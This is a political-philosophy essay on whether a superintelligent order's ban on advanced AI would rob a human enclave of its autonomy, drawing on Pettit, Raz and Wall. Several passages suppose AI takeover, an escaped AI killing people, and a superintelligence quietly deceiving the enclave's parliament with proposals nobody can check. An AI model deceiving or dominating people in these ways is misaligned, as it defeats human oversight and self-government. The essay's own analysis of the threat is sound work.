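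Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but questions whether that would be so bad. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while one with power over humanity could prevent it. Luck prefers the second future, and concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as they can be alongside a power that interferes only when it is right to do so. He compares this to parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy, but that parents should dominate their children as little as possible.

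Luck's argument is a good defence of an order that stops the enclave from releasing a plague, but a weaker defence of permanent power over adults. Luck doesn't claim that the adults are like children, and children grow up, while the enclave would never outgrow a permanent ban. Luck also isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to hold such power. Even if it were, the residents would still be dominated, though they would have a good reason to accept it.

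Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can claim non-domination from outsiders, so an enclave that became a dictatorship might lose its claim to be left alone. *The Domination of States* argues instead that anyone who dominates even an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to set up a political order of their own. On that view, outsiders might be right to help the dictator's victims but would still wrong them by taking control of the enclave.

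### Options worth having

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought of autonomous people as part-authors of their own lives. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: the mental capacity to shape a life, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Whether the enclave's range of options is adequate depends on what its members want to do.

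Raz's example of someone with an inadequate range of options is a man trapped in a pit, who has only trivial choices. A resident who can choose a career, a spouse, a religion and a government has far better options. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall examines a test from Raz based on whether people can exercise all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining and feeling affection. The enclave would pass this test, but Wall objects to it because the Old Order Amish would pass too, even though he thinks their community offers its members too few options for autonomy.

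Wall prefers to consider people individually. He calls an option "vital" if someone needs it to go on with the life they have already chosen. If a man has built his life around family farming and the market destroys family farms, having many other jobs to choose from may not restore his autonomy. Similarly, the ban takes a vital option away from a 50-year-old engineer who has trained large models since she was 25. But it may protect a vital option for a translator of the same age, whose profession might end if the engineers could build what they liked. The ban could increase autonomy for many of the people who came to live without advanced AI.

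Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, so people lose nothing of value when a bad option disappears. If that is right, the engineer can't complain about losing the chance to build something that might escape and kill people. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds his claims too strong, and Wall thinks some people don't have an adequate range of options without a few bad ones. Even if Raz is right, an AI that its owners could reliably control might be a good option, and the ban removes that too.

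None of this gives the engineer a right to build. Wall distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to it. A claim exists only if the interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others. The order could admit that it had taken away her life's work and still judge the danger to everyone else too great.

### Four premises

The argument that the ban destroys the enclave's autonomy can be set out like this:

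1. The enclave exists so that its people can govern themselves.
2. A people governs itself only if no outsider can overrule its decisions at will.
3. Under the ban, the surrounding order could overrule the enclave's decisions at will.
4. Without the ban, it could not.

If all four are true, the ban defeats the purpose of the enclave.

Securing autonomy was only part of the enclave's purpose. Most residents moved there to live without advanced AI, and self-government is partly a means to that. They would probably rather keep their way of life under a mild protector than be fully independent and lose it.

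Japan and Germany are the best counterexamples to the claim about outsiders. Both renounced nuclear weapons, and neither could defeat the United States or Russia in a war. Yet they elect their own governments, write their own laws and quarrel openly with their protectors. It would be odd to say they don't govern themselves.

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody can overrule Germany or Japan at will. Both have allies, the right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a latent capacity to build nuclear weapons. Germany hosts a uranium enrichment plant, and Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure. Leaving the treaty would help Germany less, because it also gave up nuclear weapons in its 1990 reunification treaty, which has no exit clause. The enclave would have no such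 allies and no right to leave the ban, and its latent capacity to build advanced AI would fade.

The reply works, but it also makes the claim about outsiders less demanding. A people needs something that makes it difficult to overrule, even if it couldn't win a war. Åland has this through treaties and a veto, without nuclear weapons. So a ban doesn't settle whether the order could overrule the enclave at will, which depends partly on the order's own laws and divisions.

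*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, gives another reason for hope. It argues that a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims, and that weaker minds' decisions could then remain their own, just as people live within the laws of physics without being coerced by them. But on Pettit's account only agents can dominate, which is why a storm that destroys the harvest doesn't make the farmers any less free. Physics makes no choices, while a superintelligence that chose not to coerce anyone could presumably choose otherwise.

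The last premise is the weakest. An enclave with a small AI of its own would still be no match for a neighbour with a million times its resources. The LessWrong post assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, whether AIs took over or humans aligned them perfectly. It adds that a small share of matter permanently limits how far the minds in it can grow. If so, the enclave's small territory would limit it even if its engineers were free to build anything, and the ban would take away little real independence.

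There are two reasons not to accept this completely. In the first years the order may be weak enough for a small AI to matter. A commenter on the post also thinks humans might die out if they were slightly less valuable to the AIs, and might get a real share of power if they were slightly more valuable. An AI of their own could conceivably change which of these happens.

The objection also creates a problem for the order, which could no longer justify the ban by citing fear of a rival. It would have to argue that the enclave's AI could do great damage without giving the residents any control over their future. That is quite possible, since an escaped AI could kill many people without protecting anyone.

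### Proposals that nobody can check

Even if a small AI couldn't defend the enclave, it might help residents understand their neighbour. Suppose the order proposes a new water treaty, with 4,000 pages of hydrology and a promise that both sides will benefit. Parliament may debate it for a year and vote freely, but if nobody in the enclave can check the hydrology, members are voting on little more than whether to trust the order.

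Working harder would help only if the residents could recognise a bad proposal when they studied it. Suppose the order sends 200 proposals a year, ten of which quietly harm the enclave, and parliament's staff study 20 chosen at random. If they recognise every harmful proposal they study, they have a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance is about 10 per cent. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive them could probably make that chance much lower.

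Manipulation is a form of domination that involves no force. Pettit counts it, along with deception, as interference, and Raz made freedom from it a condition of autonomy. It also weakens Sparrow's requirement that power answer to reason, because people can't contest a decision if they can't tell a good reason from a bad one.

Patients don't understand their surgeons either, and few people would call them unfree. But a patient can ask another surgeon, who may want to find a rival's mistake. If there were several independent AIs outside, the enclave could similarly reward each for criticising the others' proposals. If they were all copies of one system, the enclave would not be getting an independent second opinion.

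The residents' simplest protection is to say no. If every proposal lapses unless parliament approves it, and the order may not punish a refusal, residents can keep things as they are when they don't understand a proposal. They would miss some excellent treaties by doing so. A lenient ban would also let them use AI below the forbidden level to check calculations and translate technical language, though that AI might miss a deception by something far more intelligent.

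### Children who never signed

The founders at least agreed to the ban. If everyone votes from 18 and lives to 80, with equal numbers of people at every age, then after 31 years half the voters will have had no say in the treaty. After 62 years none of the original voters will be left. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* includes a variant with a 1,000-year ban, which would outlast the last of the original voters by more than nine centuries.

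Later generations can usually repeal the laws they inherit, but the enclave's descendants could not repeal the ban without the order's permission. Wall thinks autonomous people must be able to make binding commitments, such as marriage, but only within limits, because a life without meaningful choices isn't autonomous even if someone freely chose it. This supports the founders' right to bind themselves, but doesn't give them a right to bind their grandchildren.

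The idea of vital options complicates this. The grandchildren won't have spent 25 years training models, so the ban won't destroy a career any of them has built. They would suffer less from it than the first engineers did, though they would also have agreed to it less.

They might also come not to want AI at all, particularly if their schools taught them to find it disgusting. Berlin compared becoming free by giving up a desire to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman asks instead how people formed their desires. A woman who accepts a strict religious life is free in his sense if she knew of other reasonable options, could have taken them, and weighed them rationally. Children in KH's sealed galaxy would fail that test, whereas an enclave on Earth could let its children visit the outside world.

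A review every 30 years would give each generation some say. The order would still refuse to let the ban lapse automatically, but the treaty could require it to prove at each review that the danger remained, and to loosen any part of the ban it could no longer justify.

### From chips to classrooms and brains

On Berlin's account, the ban takes little from the enclave only if it stays narrow, and the order's reasons for the ban would tend to widen it. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI, knowledge becomes the scarcer ingredient, so education becomes an obvious thing to control. But the mathematics used to train a model, mainly linear algebra, calculus and probability, is also used to forecast the weather and test new drugs. Keeping it out of the university would damage much of the science faculty.

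Research raises similar problems. A neuroscientist who discovers how children learn from so few examples may also have discovered a much better way to train AI. The order could ask to read her work before publication, then to approve her experiments. Each request might look reasonable on its own, but after twenty of them the enclave would no longer have independent science.

Human enhancement is harder still, because people ten times as clever could build far more, which is what the order is meant to prevent. KH would leave room for slow enhancement, but an enforcer could allow it only by staying ahead of the people it was watching, so their progress would bring them no closer to independence. If it couldn't stay ahead, it would have to limit how intelligent they became, and the ban would extend from machines to the kind of people who could live in the enclave.

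KH's loosely worded ban would stay current, but it would give the enforcing AI the kind of discretion that Pettit calls arbitrary. A cap on the number of operations in a training run would leave the AI far less discretion but would soon be out of date. Sparrow considers building limits into the AI's own motives, so that it could never want to exceed its role. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

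### Whose purpose the ban defeats

A narrow ban helps secure the enclave's purpose for the million and a half residents who came to live without advanced AI, because it stops a few neighbours from ending their way of life. An AI enforcer that became part of daily life, for example by reading children's textbooks, would defeat that purpose, because these residents moved there to avoid AI.

The half million came because they would not accept rule by AI successors, and the ban is itself a rule made by successors. It defeats the main purpose of coming for the engineers among them, who wanted powerful AI under human control. If the limit is high enough to allow useful tools, the engineers can still do some of the work they care about. But they would not gain the independence they hoped for, and they probably could not have gained it by building powerful AI either.

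The engineers' neighbours can also outvote them every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the permanent minority as a standard difficulty for the idea that people are free because their society governs itself. An enclave could be collectively autonomous, with a large majority sincerely in favour of the ban, without its engineers being any freer. Separate enclaves for the two groups would solve this, if the order were willing to give up territory for both.

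### Making unequal power less arbitrary

Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so an enclave that can't escape it may still be able to reduce it. He offers three rough tests. In the eyeball test, people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. In the tough-luck test, citizens who lose out from a decision can regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. In the straight-talk test, the representatives of different peoples can speak plainly, and none of them has to beg or is able to command. He designed the tough-luck test for citizens and their own state, but it also applies well to the order's inspectors.

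| Test | Question for the enclave | Feature that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeball | Can an engineer argue with an inspector without fear? | A complaints court whose judges the order doesn't choose alone |
| Tough luck | Can staff see the closure of their laboratory as bad luck? | Published rules that also bind the order's own colonies |
| Straight talk | Can an envoy refuse a proposal bluntly? | Medicines and chips promised years ahead, whatever parliament votes |

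The treaty could also require a closure order to wait for the court's ruling unless the danger was immediate. It could give inspection and supply to separate bodies, so that an inspector who disliked an engineer could not delay her mother's medicine.

Sparrow would answer that a superintelligence could ignore all of this, and that the final check on any government is the people's ability to overthrow it. He is right that these features would not make the enclave free in Pettit's sense. They would still do some good if breaking the rules had bad consequences for somebody inside the order, such as a lost case, an angry ally or a divided public. If a single AI ran everything, they would be little more than a record of its promises.

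Founders with limited bargaining power should probably use most of it to secure a veto like Åland's over any extension of the ban. A narrow ban leaves most residents with nearly everything they came for, but without a veto they could lose it through a series of small, reasonable requests to extend the ban.
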